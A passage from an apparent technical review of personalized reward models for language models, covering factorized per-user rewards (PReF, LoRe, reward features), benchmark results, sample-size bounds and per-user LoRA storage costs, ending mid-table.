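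For the second test, Rezk and colleagues needed text that users had written themselves. Their benchmark, Pref-LaMP, compares the title a model writes for a researcher's abstract with the researcher's own title. The table shows each reward model's accuracy and the word overlap (ROUGE-1, out of 100) between generated and real titles, for policies with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy (%) | Overlap, 0.5B | Overlap, 7B |
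|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | – | 40.3 | 45.5 |
| Population reward model | 85.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 40.9 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 31.0 | 37.6 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 48.9 |

Guiding the policy with a population model that was 85% accurate produced almost the same titles as guiding it with a per-user model barely better than guessing. The population model scored the guided policy above the unguided one in 99.9% of cases, yet overlap with the real titles rose by only half a point at 7B. Evaluating a policy with the reward model that guided it is therefore badly misleading. P-DPO scored 40.7, hardly above the 0.5B policy alone. Rezk and colleagues list that same P-DPO result for all four policy sizes they tested, so the effect of P-DPO on larger models remains unknown.

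However, Pref-LaMP is a poor test of taste. The rejected title in each comparison belongs to a different paper on a similar topic, so a model can usually pick the right title by matching it to the abstract. That would explain how a population model reaches 85% without any information about the author. Retrieved examples may help partly because researchers reuse their technical vocabulary. Since the titles changed so little under most reward models, the experiment may be more informative about guided decoding, in which a model trained on complete responses scores unfinished ones.

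### Choosing among complete responses

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, returned to best-of-n, which scores only complete responses. A 7-billion-parameter policy read a user's profile and wrote 64 candidates for each prompt. They measured each candidate's overlap with a reference text for that user on nine datasets, which included headlines, tweets, long answers and product recommendations. Picking the candidate with the most overlap sets the upper limit for any selection method. The best of four general-purpose reward models captured at most 23% of the possible gain over a single response, and less than 12% on eight of the datasets.

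In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three domains, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all of them. These results are consistent with general-purpose models struggling with individual tastes.

Ma and colleagues replaced the large reward model with a network of 2.8 million parameters. The policy has already processed the prompt, the profile and each response, so the small network predicts the overlap from the policy's internal vectors for these three. They trained it on the policy's own candidate responses, with measured overlap as the target. This ranker beat all four general-purpose models on every dataset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned for each dataset did better, but a 30-million-parameter version of the ranker recovered 45% to 94% of its gain. Scoring takes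 about one ten-thousandth as much computation, although the system still has to write 64 responses. Using the ranker to guide a single response as it was written captured only a small part of the benefit.

On the three recommendation datasets, Ma and colleagues also compared their ranker with methods that fit parameters to each user's comparisons. The ranker performed about as well as VPL and better than PAL, PReF and LoRe. It did slightly worse than GPO, a network that reads a user's labelled examples. When Ma and colleagues gave each user somebody else's fitted parameters or examples, the overlap of the selected responses, measured from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including their own.

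So the per-user parameters contributed almost nothing to the choice. Ma and colleagues say this is because the policy had already been given the user's profile, so all 64 candidates were personal and the ranker only had to pick the one closest to what that user would write. Personal parameters might still matter more when the candidates come from a policy that has no information about the user. Overlap with a single reference is also a narrow measure of quality, because a user might prefer a response that shares few words with it, and Ma and colleagues did not ask any users.

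## Shared reward functions with individual weights, 2025

In March and April 2025, three groups published nearly the same per-user reward model under different names. Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, called it a reward-feature model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, called it PReF, and Bose and colleagues called it LoRe. All three build each user's reward from the same $K$ functions, known as basis reward functions:

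$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)=w_u^\top\phi(x,y).$$

A shared network $\phi$ reads the prompt and response and returns $K$ scores. The user's reward is the sum of these scores, weighted by the user's own weights $w_u$. Park and colleagues analysed this inner product in 2024, and PAL-B is a special case of it. The 2025 papers added practical ways to train the model and tested it on far more users.

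Suppose there are two basis functions, and one happens to measure how detailed a response is and the other how warm it is. Dana's weights are 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for warmth, and Emil's are the reverse.

| | Detail | Warmth | Dana's reward | Emil's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Response B | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Dana's reward gap is 1.4 in favour of A, so the model predicts that she picks A 80% of the time. Emil's gap is 0.4 in favour of B, so the model predicts that he picks A 40% of the time.

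The groups differ in how much of the network they train. Barreto and colleagues replace the last layer of the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma with $K$ outputs and train the whole network. Bose and colleagues freeze a pretrained reward model and train only a matrix that turns its 4,096 features into $K$ scores. With ten basis functions and 1,000 users, their method, LoRe, has about 51,000 trainable parameters including the users' weights, compared with 2.4 million for PAL on the same features.

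A weighted sum is also convenient for the policy. The best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$, as the derivation of DPO showed. If $\pi_k$ is the best policy for basis function $k$, and a user's weights sum to one, then the best policy for that user is

$$\pi_u(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_{u,k}}.$$

A developer can therefore train $K$ policies and combine them for each user without further training. The formula is exact for whole responses, but a system that writes one token at a time can only approximate it. Bose and colleagues also derive a version of LoRe that uses the DPO loss to learn the $K$ policies directly from comparisons, but they do not test it.

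### Training the basis and the weights together

Training uses the ordinary reward-model loss, with each comparison scored by the weights of the person who made it:

$$-\sum_u\sum_{j}\log\sigma\big(w_u^\top\Delta_{uj}\big),\qquad \Delta_{uj}=\phi(x_j,y_{c,j})-\phi(x_j,y_{r,j}).$$

The vector $\Delta_{uj}$ contains the differences between the basis scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Bose and colleagues average the loss within each user before summing across users, so that users with many comparisons do not dominate. Shenfeld and colleagues sum the loss over all comparisons.

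The loss is harder to minimise than that of a population model because it depends on the product of two unknowns, the weight and the score difference. With one comparison and one basis function, the loss is 0.31 when both are 1 and when both are −1. Halfway between these equally good solutions, both are 0 and the loss rises to 0.69, so the starting point determines which solution training finds. Training is also slow when both are near 0, because the update to each is proportional to the other.

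With many users and functions, there are many such local optima. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained on the same data from different random starting points varied a lot in accuracy, and they warn that training can end with user vectors that carry no information. They therefore start training from a rough solution. They make a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, entering 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the rank-$K$ table closest to this one and splits it into a vector for each user and a vector for each pair. For example, if half the users answer 1, 0, 1 to three pairs and the other half answer 0, 1, 0, the decomposition returns two patterns, one for each half.

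The user vectors become the starting weights. The network first learns to reproduce the pair vectors from the text, then training with the usual loss refines the network and the weights together. A ridge penalty keeps the weights from growing too large. Across ten training runs, accuracy varied much more without the SVD, particularly for new users, and it also varied more without the penalty.

The table is only useful if several people judge the same pair, which almost never happened in PRISM. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to simulate the PRISM participants from their profiles, and collected about 110,000 choices, with 50 simulated participants judging each pair. PReF's results on PRISM therefore measure how well it predicts the choices GPT-4o simulated. The other two groups train by gradient descent without such a table, so they don't need several people to judge the same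 pair.

### Why a single basis function has no fixed meaning

The data determine each user's reward but not how the model divides it between basis functions and weights. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$w_u^\top\phi(x,y)=\big(w_u^\top R^{-1}\big)\big(R\,\phi(x,y)\big),$$

so a model can replace the basis by $R\phi$, adjust everyone's weights to match, and make exactly the same predictions.

If detail and warmth in the example are replaced by their sum and their difference, response A scores 4 and 2, and response B scores 3 and −1. Dana's weights become 0.5 and 0.3, and Emil's become 0.5 and −0.3. The reward gaps are still 1.4 in favour of A for Dana and 0.4 in favour of B for Emil. Emil's original weights were both positive, but his weight on the difference, detail minus warmth, is negative. No number of comparisons could show which description is right, because both give every response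 the same reward.

Each basis function, and each user's weight on it, is therefore partly arbitrary. Eldagla and colleagues note that a suitable $R$ can give a basis function any degree of similarity to a concept such as formality without changing any prediction. They interpret only whole reward functions, because these do not have this problem.

The simplest case is a change of scale, in which every basis score becomes ten times larger and every weight ten times smaller. Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the scores or the weights tended to become very large, which made the model less useful later on, so they used the ridge penalty. But the penalty depends only on the length of each user's vector, so it is the same for two bases that differ by a rotation.

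They nevertheless obtained sensible labels. They found the directions along which the basis scores of different responses varied most, showed GPT-4 the responses at both ends of each direction, and asked what distinguished them. The answers included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to the traits they had given their simulated users. These directions stay the same when the basis is rotated, but they change if training scales one function more than another. Eldagla and colleagues instead suggest finding the main directions in which users' rewards differ from the population's. Those directions are the same in every basis.

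*FaST* (2025) uses named features, defined in advance, as its basis functions. A frozen model scores each feature, and *FaST* learns only each user's weights. This makes the weights easy to interpret, but, as in conjoint analysis, the model cannot learn a preference for a feature that isn't on the list.

The ambiguity can also affect predictions for new users. Suppose training doubles the detail scores and halves everyone's weight on detail. Rewards for users seen in training stay the same, but the ridge penalty on a new user's weights is now a quarter as large for the same taste for detail, so a few comparisons will move the estimate further than before. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by penalising the size of the change in the reward function, which does not depend on the basis.

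### Positive shares and signed weights

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The other two methods allow any weights, including negative ones. Barreto and colleagues say LoRe's rule slightly limits what the model can express.

The restriction is most severe with one basis function, because the only possible share is 1. Every user then has the same reward, and LoRe is a population model. With signed weights, a single function can represent both a user who likes formality and one who dislikes it.

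Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated users with likes and dislikes among ten concepts. For 37% of the response pairs, at least two users had opposite preferences. With one basis function, LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, no better than guessing, while their own model with signed weights predicted 89.0%. With two functions, LoRe reached 88.8%. Its two functions can be $v$ and $-v$, so a user with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 has the reward $0.4v$, and one with the shares reversed has $-0.4v$.

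One extra function is generally enough to make up for LoRe's restriction to positive shares. Signed weights on two functions can place a user anywhere in a plane, while positive shares of three functions can place a user only inside a triangle, but a large enough triangle contains all the seen users. The same holds in higher dimensions. The restriction therefore matters little when $K$ is 10 or 20, except for a new user whose tastes lie outside the region enclosed by the basis functions. PAL's prototypes have the same limitation.

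### Fitting a new user

For a new user, all three methods freeze the basis and fit only the weights. In PReF, the weights minimise

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(w^\top\Delta_j\big)+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

This is a logistic regression with $K$ unknowns. The vectors $\Delta_j$ are now known, so the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent will find it from any starting point.

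Suppose a new user, Finn, chooses response A over response B in the example, where A scores 2 higher on detail and 1 lower on warmth. With $\beta=1$, his weights are 0.47 for detail and −0.24 for warmth, and the model predicts a 76% chance that he would make the same choice again. LoRe has no penalty, so its loss after one choice is lowest when the function that most favours the chosen response gets all the weight. The best-fitting shares are therefore 1 for detail and 0 for warmth. One choice is weak evidence for such a one-sided taste, although further comparisons would correct the shares, and stopping the fitting early would make them less extreme.

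Neither method starts from the population's average preferences. Before Finn has answered anything, PReF scores all responses equally. Eldagla and colleagues do start from the average, as the hierarchical models of the 1990s did. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) has a similar aim and learns starting weights that fit a new user well after one or a few steps of gradient descent.

Lee and colleagues found that PAL, LoRe and PReF each took between 83 and 114 milliseconds to fit a user's weights, while an encoder that reads the comparisons and outputs the weights took 0.6 milliseconds. At those speeds, a million users would take over 30 hours with PReF and about ten minutes with the encoder. Thirty hours is not much computing for that many people, but the delay could matter if the system refits the weights after every choice.

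### Choosing which questions to ask

A new user will only answer so many questions, so it helps to ask informative ones. Shenfeld and colleagues choose the pair of responses whose reward gap is the most uncertain, given the answers so far. They keep track of the information about the user's weights in a matrix,

$$H=\beta I+\sum_{s}\sigma'\big(w^\top\Delta_s\big)\,\Delta_s\Delta_s^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the questions already answered and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is greatest when the model expects a 50-to-50 choice, so answers that the model could not predict add the most information. The next question is the pair with the largest value of

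$$\sqrt{\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta}.$$

Suppose a user has answered one question, about two responses that differed by 2 in detail and were equally warm. With $\beta=1$, the uncertainty is 1.50 for another pair of the same kind and 2.00 for a pair that differs by 2 in warmth alone, so the rule selects a question about warmth next. The method can also create new questions by computing the most informative $\Delta$ and having a language model generate two responses that differ by approximately $\Delta$.

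With simulated users, 15 questions chosen by this rule gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. The rule's weakness is that it measures uncertainty about the reward gap rather than about the user's choice. A gap that could be anywhere between 4 and 8 is very uncertain, but the user will almost certainly pick the first response, so asking would reveal little. The rule Houlsby and colleagues used in 2012 avoids such pairs.

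### Thirteen hidden likes and dislikes

Barreto and colleagues simulated users so that they could vary how many supplied comparisons and how much they disagreed. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, including its length, average word length, proportion of adverbs, alliteration and the proportion of words that also appear in the prompt. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each feature, which gives 8,192 possible users, and always picks the response with the higher total score across the features. In the standard setting, a user likes each feature with probability 0.7. Sixty users made the training choices, on about 61,000 pairs of responses from the public UltraFeedback dataset, and the researchers held back another 500 users for testing.

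The model had no access to the 13 features, so it learned its own basis functions, usually 32, from the choices. The table gives its accuracy for the 500 unseen users. A population model scored 62.6%.

| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 76.6 |
| 50 | 77.7 |
| 90 | 79.0 |

Barreto and colleagues emphasise the result with 30 comparisons, where the personal model was 14 points better than the population model. With ten comparisons it was 8 points better, and with five or fewer it was worse. These users agree with each other more than they disagree, since each likes about nine of the 13 features on average, and a model that fits a new user's weights from scratch must learn this shared taste again. Starting from the population's weights would probably have removed most of the disadvantage with few comparisons.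 Park and colleagues' personal film rankings of 2015 had the same problem for users with few ratings.

Personal weights alone made almost no difference when Barreto and colleagues kept the population model's internal features and refitted only its last layer to each new user's ten comparisons. Accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as with no personalisation. They conclude that a network trained without data on who made each choice does not learn the features on which people differ. That is plausible, but the refitted layer also had 1,024 weights per user instead of 32, which is a lot to estimate from ten comparisons. A version of Park and colleagues' 2024 method reached only 55.4%, but that test also used the new users' few comparisons to train the shared layers, which Park and colleagues freeze for new users.

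Two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, received the ten comparisons in their prompts and did no better than chance. Barreto and colleagues suspected that the models ignored the examples and picked the response they considered better, a judgment that has little to do with alliteration or adverbs. They tested this with a simulated user who always preferred the response with the higher helpfulness score in the dataset. Gemini predicted 63.4% of this user's choices with no examples and 62.0% with ten, so the examples made little difference. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. FSPO also showed that a small model can learn to use such examples with training.

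Accuracy for unseen users rose with the number of people in the training data, in line with an error bound that Barreto and colleagues derive. As users' tastes became more varied, the population model got worse, while the personal model hardly changed as long as it had at least 32 basis functions.

They also used both models for best-of-n selection among up to 40 responses to each prompt from two larger Gemma models. After 30 comparisons from each new user, the personal model's pick scored higher with that user more often than the population model's did, and its lead grew with the number of responses. They scored the picks with the simulated users' own formula, which avoids both the doubts about language-model judges and the noise in human choices.

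Barreto and colleagues also used publicly available reward models as simulated users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. They treated each model in turn as the new user and trained on the choices of the rest. With 50 comparisons, the personal model matched or beat the population model in most cases. They had removed every pair on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test covers only the pairs where personalisation could help most.

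### Twenty-eight volunteers

PReF is the only one of the three methods its developers tested on people who could judge new responses. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the basis functions on 84 simulated users. Each was GPT-4o instructed to prefer two traits (such as verbose and formal, or concise and humorous) from seven opposing pairs. On these users, a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many comparisons as PReF to reach the same accuracy.

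They then recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, each with two responses, and picked the better response or neither. PReF chose the first 15 questions and used the answers to estimate the volunteer's weights. For the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's ordinary answer and the other was a personalised version of it. The volunteers did not know that the second half was different. They preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

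The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent choices, which suggests that the volunteers differed a lot from one another. Some preferred the personalised response almost every time, and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven pairs of traits may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about.

Basis functions learned entirely from simulated users were useful for real ones, which is encouraging. But the study does not show how much of the 67% is due to the individual weights. To produce the personalised response, GPT-4o rewrote its ordinary answer many times with randomly chosen traits, and PReF picked the version that best suited the volunteer. The ordinary answer was neither rewritten nor chosen from alternatives. A population reward model choosing from the same rewritten answers might also have beaten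 it, if most volunteers liked, say, engaging and confident answers, but the experiment did not include this comparison. FSPO's study of 50 people, published at about the same time, did not include it either.

### LoRe on 2,000 simulated users

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe with the simulated users of PersonalLLM, who each score responses with a weighted average of ten existing reward models. They created 1,000 seen users with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 unseen users with nine each. Each comparison paired the user's most and least preferred of eight responses. In the most varied population, LoRe predicted 93.3% of unseen users' choices, while a population model predicted 86.4%. In the most uniform population, the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%.

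These users have exactly the form that LoRe assumes, but the advantage did not reappear when Lee and colleagues repeated the test with another backbone, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that they trained in full. The table gives percentage accuracy for the most varied population. VRF is Lee and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Bose, seen | Bose, unseen | Lee, seen | Lee, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
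| Population model | 86.3 | 86.4 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| VPL | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| PAL | 85.0 | 86.5 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| LoRe | 94.3 | 93.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| PReF | – | – | 94.4 | 81.1 |
| VRF | – | – | 95.6 | 95.1 |

With the new backbone, the population model improved by 4 points and LoRe fell by almost 5, leaving it behind the population model. PReF did well on seen users but lost 13 points on unseen ones. Its basis functions could evidently describe the seen users, so the problem is most likely in estimating new users' weights from a few comparisons. Lee and colleagues blame fitting each user in isolation and using a single best value without accounting for its uncertainty.

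VRF also gives each user positive shares of shared reward functions, so the weighted sum is not the problem. An encoder reads the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over their tastes. Each shared function has its own distribution, and the user's shares depend on how close their distribution is to each of these. Training also keeps the shared functions distinct from one another. Without that step, accuracy on unseen users fell from 95.1% to 91.4%, less than one percentage point above the population model.

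A population model is right 90% of the time on what is supposed to be PersonalLLM's most varied population, which leaves little room for personalisation. The ten reward models mostly agree on which of eight responses is best and which is worst. Real people's choices are noisier and harder to predict, and Eldagla and colleagues found that a formatting fault in LoRe's released code had inflated its original accuracies on them.

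## How many people and how many comparisons are needed, 2025 to 2026

Developers who train shared basis functions on a limited budget have to decide how many people to recruit and how many comparisons to collect from each. A thousand comparisons can come from ten people who make a hundred each, or from a thousand people who make one each. Barreto and colleagues derived an error bound that favours the thousand people, but it applies to a narrower problem than training a per-user model.

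### A bound with two kinds of variance

Suppose $m$ people, drawn at random from the population that the model will serve, make $n$ comparisons each. Take one fixed model. Let $L_S$ be its average loss on these $mn$ comparisons and $L$ its average loss over the whole population, with the loss capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L-L_S|\;\le\;\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_w}{n}+V_b\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

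The within-user variance $V_w$ measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and the between-user variance $V_b$ measures how much people's average losses differ. One person's average over $n$ comparisons has variance $V_w/n+V_b$. Asking that person more questions reduces the first term. The second term remains because the model predicts some people better than others, and only averaging over more people reduces it.

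This example uses $V_w=0.04$, $V_b=0.02$ and 95% confidence, which gives $g=3.69$. With 100 people and ten comparisons each, the inner bracket is 0.004 + 0.02 = 0.024 and the bound is 0.056. With 1,000 people and one comparison each, the inner bracket rises to 0.06, but the bound falls to 0.022 because $m$ is larger.

| People | 1 comparison each | 10 each | 100 each | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
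| 10 | 0.367 | 0.304 | 0.297 | 0.296 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

The last column shows the uncertainty that remains however many comparisons each person makes. Even if a developer knew the exact average loss of each of 100 people, their overall average could still differ from the population's because they are only a sample. An average based on 1,000 comparisons from 100 people has the same variance as one based on only 250 comparisons from 250 different people.

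For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a different person. Barreto and colleagues recommend this in principle but acknowledge that recruiting so many people may not be feasible.

The between-user variance depends on the model as well as the population. In the first section's example, 80% of users choose a response with probability 0.9, the other 20% choose it with probability 0.2, and a pooled model predicts 0.76 for everyone. Its average loss, before rescaling, is 0.39 for the majority and 1.20 for the minority, which gives a between-user variance of 0.104. A model that predicted each user's true probability would have losses of 0.33 and 0.50, and a variance of 0.005. A good per-user model can therefore shrink the between-user term, which could otherwise be reduced only by adding more people.

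The bound also assumes that the people who supply the comparisons resemble the eventual users. When Barreto and colleagues simulated a mismatch between the two groups, both of their models lost accuracy, the population model much more than the personal one.

### Why one comparison each is poor training data

The bound applies to a model chosen before the comparisons are collected, so it is a better guide to testing than to training. A developer can use it to estimate how many people to recruit to measure a finished model's loss.

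Barreto and colleagues derive a second bound for models chosen after looking at the data, as happens in training. It has a similar form, but with $g=\ln(2N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of models needed to approximate every model that training could produce. If each user has their own free weights, $N$ grows exponentially with the number of users. With 1,000 users, ten weights each and ten possible values per weight, there are $10^{10{,}000}$ combinations and $g$ is about 23,000. With one comparison from each user, the bound is far above 1, the largest possible loss, and each new user adds ten unknown weights along with their one comparison.

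Suppose the model has a single basis function, which measures length, and each person makes only one choice. Training can fit every choice by giving a positive weight to each person who picked the longer response and a negative weight to everyone else. A basis function that counted commas would fit just as well, as long as the two responses in each pair had different numbers of commas. A second choice from each person can separate the two explanations. If people choose by length, those who picked the longer response the first time should tend to do so again.

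With $K$ basis functions, a user's weights can usually fit any $K$ choices perfectly, whatever the functions measure, so learning the functions generally requires more than $K$ choices per user. A prior on the weights lowers this requirement because the model can then learn from how two choices by the same person correlate across many people. It still needs at least two choices per person, and more are better.

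Barreto and colleagues apply their second bound to new users by treating each user's weights as the result of a calculation on some extra comparisons from that user, so that only the shared network counts towards $N$. Those extra comparisons change the best division of the budget. Suppose fitting a person's weights takes 30 comparisons, the variances are as before and the total budget is 1,000 comparisons. The most precise estimate of the model's loss then comes from about 26 people, who each supply 30 comparisons for fitting and eight for measuring the loss. Measuring the loss on only one comparison per person would allow 32 people, but the estimate's variance would be about twice as large.

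Barreto and colleagues' experiments don't test the advice either. In the standard setting, 60 simulated people made about 3,200 training choices each, and about three people judged each pair of responses. When the researchers varied the number of people from 20 to 100, they lengthened training in proportion, so more people also meant more comparisons. Accuracy rose with more people, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't show how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among people. The researchers present the theory as a guide to the trade-offs and don't claim that one comparison per person is enough to train a good per-user model.

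### What the people have to care about

The diversity of users matters as well as their number, because a thousand people who differ only in how much detail they like provide no information about warmth. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, set out to prove exactly how diverse users have to be for the factorized model to learn efficiently.

In each round of Kang's setting, a random user with a random prompt sees two or more responses from the current policy and picks one. The system refits the basis functions and each user's weights to all the choices so far, then shifts the policy towards responses with higher estimated rewards, without deliberately exploring. Regret is the reward that users lose on average when the response with the highest estimated reward is not their true favourite. Kang also assumes that the possible models form a closed and bounded set, and that each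 user's favourite response to each prompt beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin.

Suppose training gets the basis functions wrong by $\varepsilon(x,y)$, a vector with one error for each function. User $u$'s reward changes by $w_u^\top\varepsilon$, and the average squared change across users is

$$\varepsilon^\top G\,\varepsilon,\qquad G=\mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^\top\big].$$

If this is zero for every response, no user's choices can reveal the error. Kang's diversity condition applies to alternative models that have nearly the right weights but the wrong basis functions, and that rank the wrong response first often enough to matter. For all of these models, it requires the average of $\varepsilon^\top G\,\varepsilon$ over prompts and responses to stay above some positive number. The condition holds whenever $G$ has full rank, which means the users' weight vectors span all $K$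 dimensions.

For example, suppose three users have weights of 1, 2 and −1 on detail and no weight on warmth. They disagree strongly, but

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the second basis function could measure warmth, commas or nothing at all without changing any of their rewards. Adding more users who care only about detail would not help. If one user in 100 cared about warmth, $G$ would have full rank, but only about one comparison in 100 would contain any information about warmth.

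Kang proves that, with enough diversity, total regret stays below a constant however many rounds there are. If the system instead learns from a fixed set of comparisons between the starting policy's responses, the number of comparisons needed for an expected regret of at most $\epsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Without diversity, total regret over $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as $\log T$ in the worst case, for any method whose policy stays within a fixed factor of the starting policy.

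The fast rates come from the fixed margin, because an estimate doesn't have to be exact to put the right response first. The chance that it is still too inaccurate falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so each tenfold reduction in expected regret requires the same number of additional comparisons. Kang's formula puts that number at about 214,000 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, users choose between two responses and every harmful error raises the average loss by at least 0.1, although such bounds are often very pessimistic.

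The claim that diversity is necessary has a problem, because the two assumptions already guarantee diversity. In an appendix, Kang proves from them alone that every error large enough to matter also raises the average loss by at least some fixed amount, and the main theorem lists this property as equivalent to diversity. The $\log T$ result therefore never applies under those assumptions. This makes sense for a fixed group of users, because if nobody in the group cares about warmth, a model that gets warmth wrong still gives all of them the right responses.

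The theorem doesn't cover new users because it assumes a fixed, finite set of users who all supply comparisons. The 2024 guarantee of Park and colleagues does extend to new users, but it requires full coverage because nothing in training leads the model to represent a taste that no seen user has. Diversity among the seen users is therefore best understood as a requirement for serving new ones.

Kang's simulations agree with the positive half of the theorem. With ten users and ten basis functions, nearly all the regret occurred in the first half of 400,000 rounds. In a second test, on fixed datasets, average regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of comparisons for groups of 10, 50 and 100 users. All the groups had full-rank weights, so the simulations do not show what happens without diversity, and neither test included new users.

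### People need to judge comparable responses

Shenfeld and colleagues write that most datasets do not have several users choosing between the same two responses. They say this makes the learning problem "ill-posed", meaning that the data do not determine a unique solution.

The difficulty is clearest when each pair of responses has its own free vector, as each film does in a recommender system. Suppose Ana judges 100 pairs, Ben judges 100 others, and nobody else judges any of them. Whatever vectors the model gives Ana and Ben, it can adjust the pair vectors to reproduce all 200 choices. The data therefore contain no evidence about whether Ana and Ben have similar tastes, and more comparisons of this kind would not provide any.

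Computing the vectors from the text removes most of this freedom, because the number of shared parameters no longer grows with the number of pairs. If Ana keeps choosing short recipes and Ben keeps choosing long ones, a single function that measures length can account for both, with weights of opposite sign, even if they never judge the same two recipes. This is why LoRe can learn from data without exact overlap, while PReF's initial table of choices requires it.

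Text features can't separate a person's taste from the topics they ask about. Suppose Ana asks only about tax and prefers short answers, while Ben asks only for stories and prefers long ones. They may have different tastes, or everyone may like short tax answers and long stories. Both explanations fit their choices, but Ana would prefer a short story under the first and a long one under the second. She would have to judge some stories to show which is right.

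Kang's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that every user's prompts come from the same distribution. Barreto and colleagues' bound allows each person to have their own prompts, but it measures loss only on the kinds of prompts that person usually writes. PRISM is vulnerable to this confusion, but Community Alignment is much less so because many people judged the same prompts. Text features also can't recover a difference that the backbone doesn't represent.

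### Fitting one new user

After training has fixed the basis functions, only $K$ weights have to be estimated for a new user, but each additional weight requires more evidence. In the simulation by Barreto and colleagues, users like or dislike each of 13 features, so there are 8,192 possible users. Telling them all apart would take at least 13 choices, even with ideal questions and no noise. Five choices have only 32 possible outcomes, which helps explain why accuracy was still below 60% after five comparisons.

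Accuracy rose by only 2.4 points between 30 and 90 comparisons, and the 99% interval for the result with 30 was plus or minus 7.9 points. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar levelling off with simulated users. PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after 20.

They also varied the number of basis functions while keeping each new user's answers at 40. On their simulated version of PRISM, using more than six functions brought little further improvement. More functions can represent more kinds of taste, but the same 40 answers then have to determine more weights. The singular values of the training table, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes, also levelled off at about six. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using that point to choose $K$ without a separate search.

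Their theory gives a rough idea of how uncertainty grows. After $t$ answers, the true weights lie within a certain distance of the estimate with probability $1-\delta$. If the distance takes account of how informative the answers were, its limit is proportional to

$$K\log(t/\delta).$$

Going from six weights to 12 doubles the limit. The version that Shenfeld and colleagues can compute in practice has an extra factor of $e^K$, so the same change multiplies that version by about 800. They suspect that a better proof would give a smaller factor. The factor doesn't affect which pair PReF selects next, because it multiplies the uncertainty of every candidate pair equally.

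A large $K$ does less harm if the fitting procedure keeps most weights close to their starting values. Barreto and colleagues fitted 32 weights to 30 comparisons and still beat the population model. They used a small learning rate and only about 384 updates per user, which probably had much the same effect as a ridge penalty.

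## Low-rank adapters for each user, 2025 to 2026

User weights cannot capture a preference for something that the frozen backbone's features don't represent. The alternative is to adapt the backbone itself to each user. Fine-tuning a whole copy per person would take far too many computing resources, so researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a 2021 method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them.

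### What an adapter costs

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, each of which turns one vector into another. LoRA replaces such a matrix $\Theta_0$ with

$$\Theta_0+BA.$$

Suppose $\Theta_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8. Then $A$ reduces the input vector to eight numbers, and $B$ turns those eight into a change to the output. $\Theta_0$ has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

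With two such corrections in each of 32 layers, a user's adapter has 4.19 million numbers. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for the private adapters it tests. The table compares this design with other ways of dividing the model between shared and personal parts. Each number takes 16 bits, except in the last row, where it takes 32.

| What belongs to the user | Numbers per user | Storage per user | A million users |
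|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 full matrices | 1.07 billion | 2.1 GB | 2,100 TB |
| $A$ and $B$ | 4.19 million | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| $A$ only, with $B$ shared | 2.10 million | 4.2 MB | 4.2 TB |
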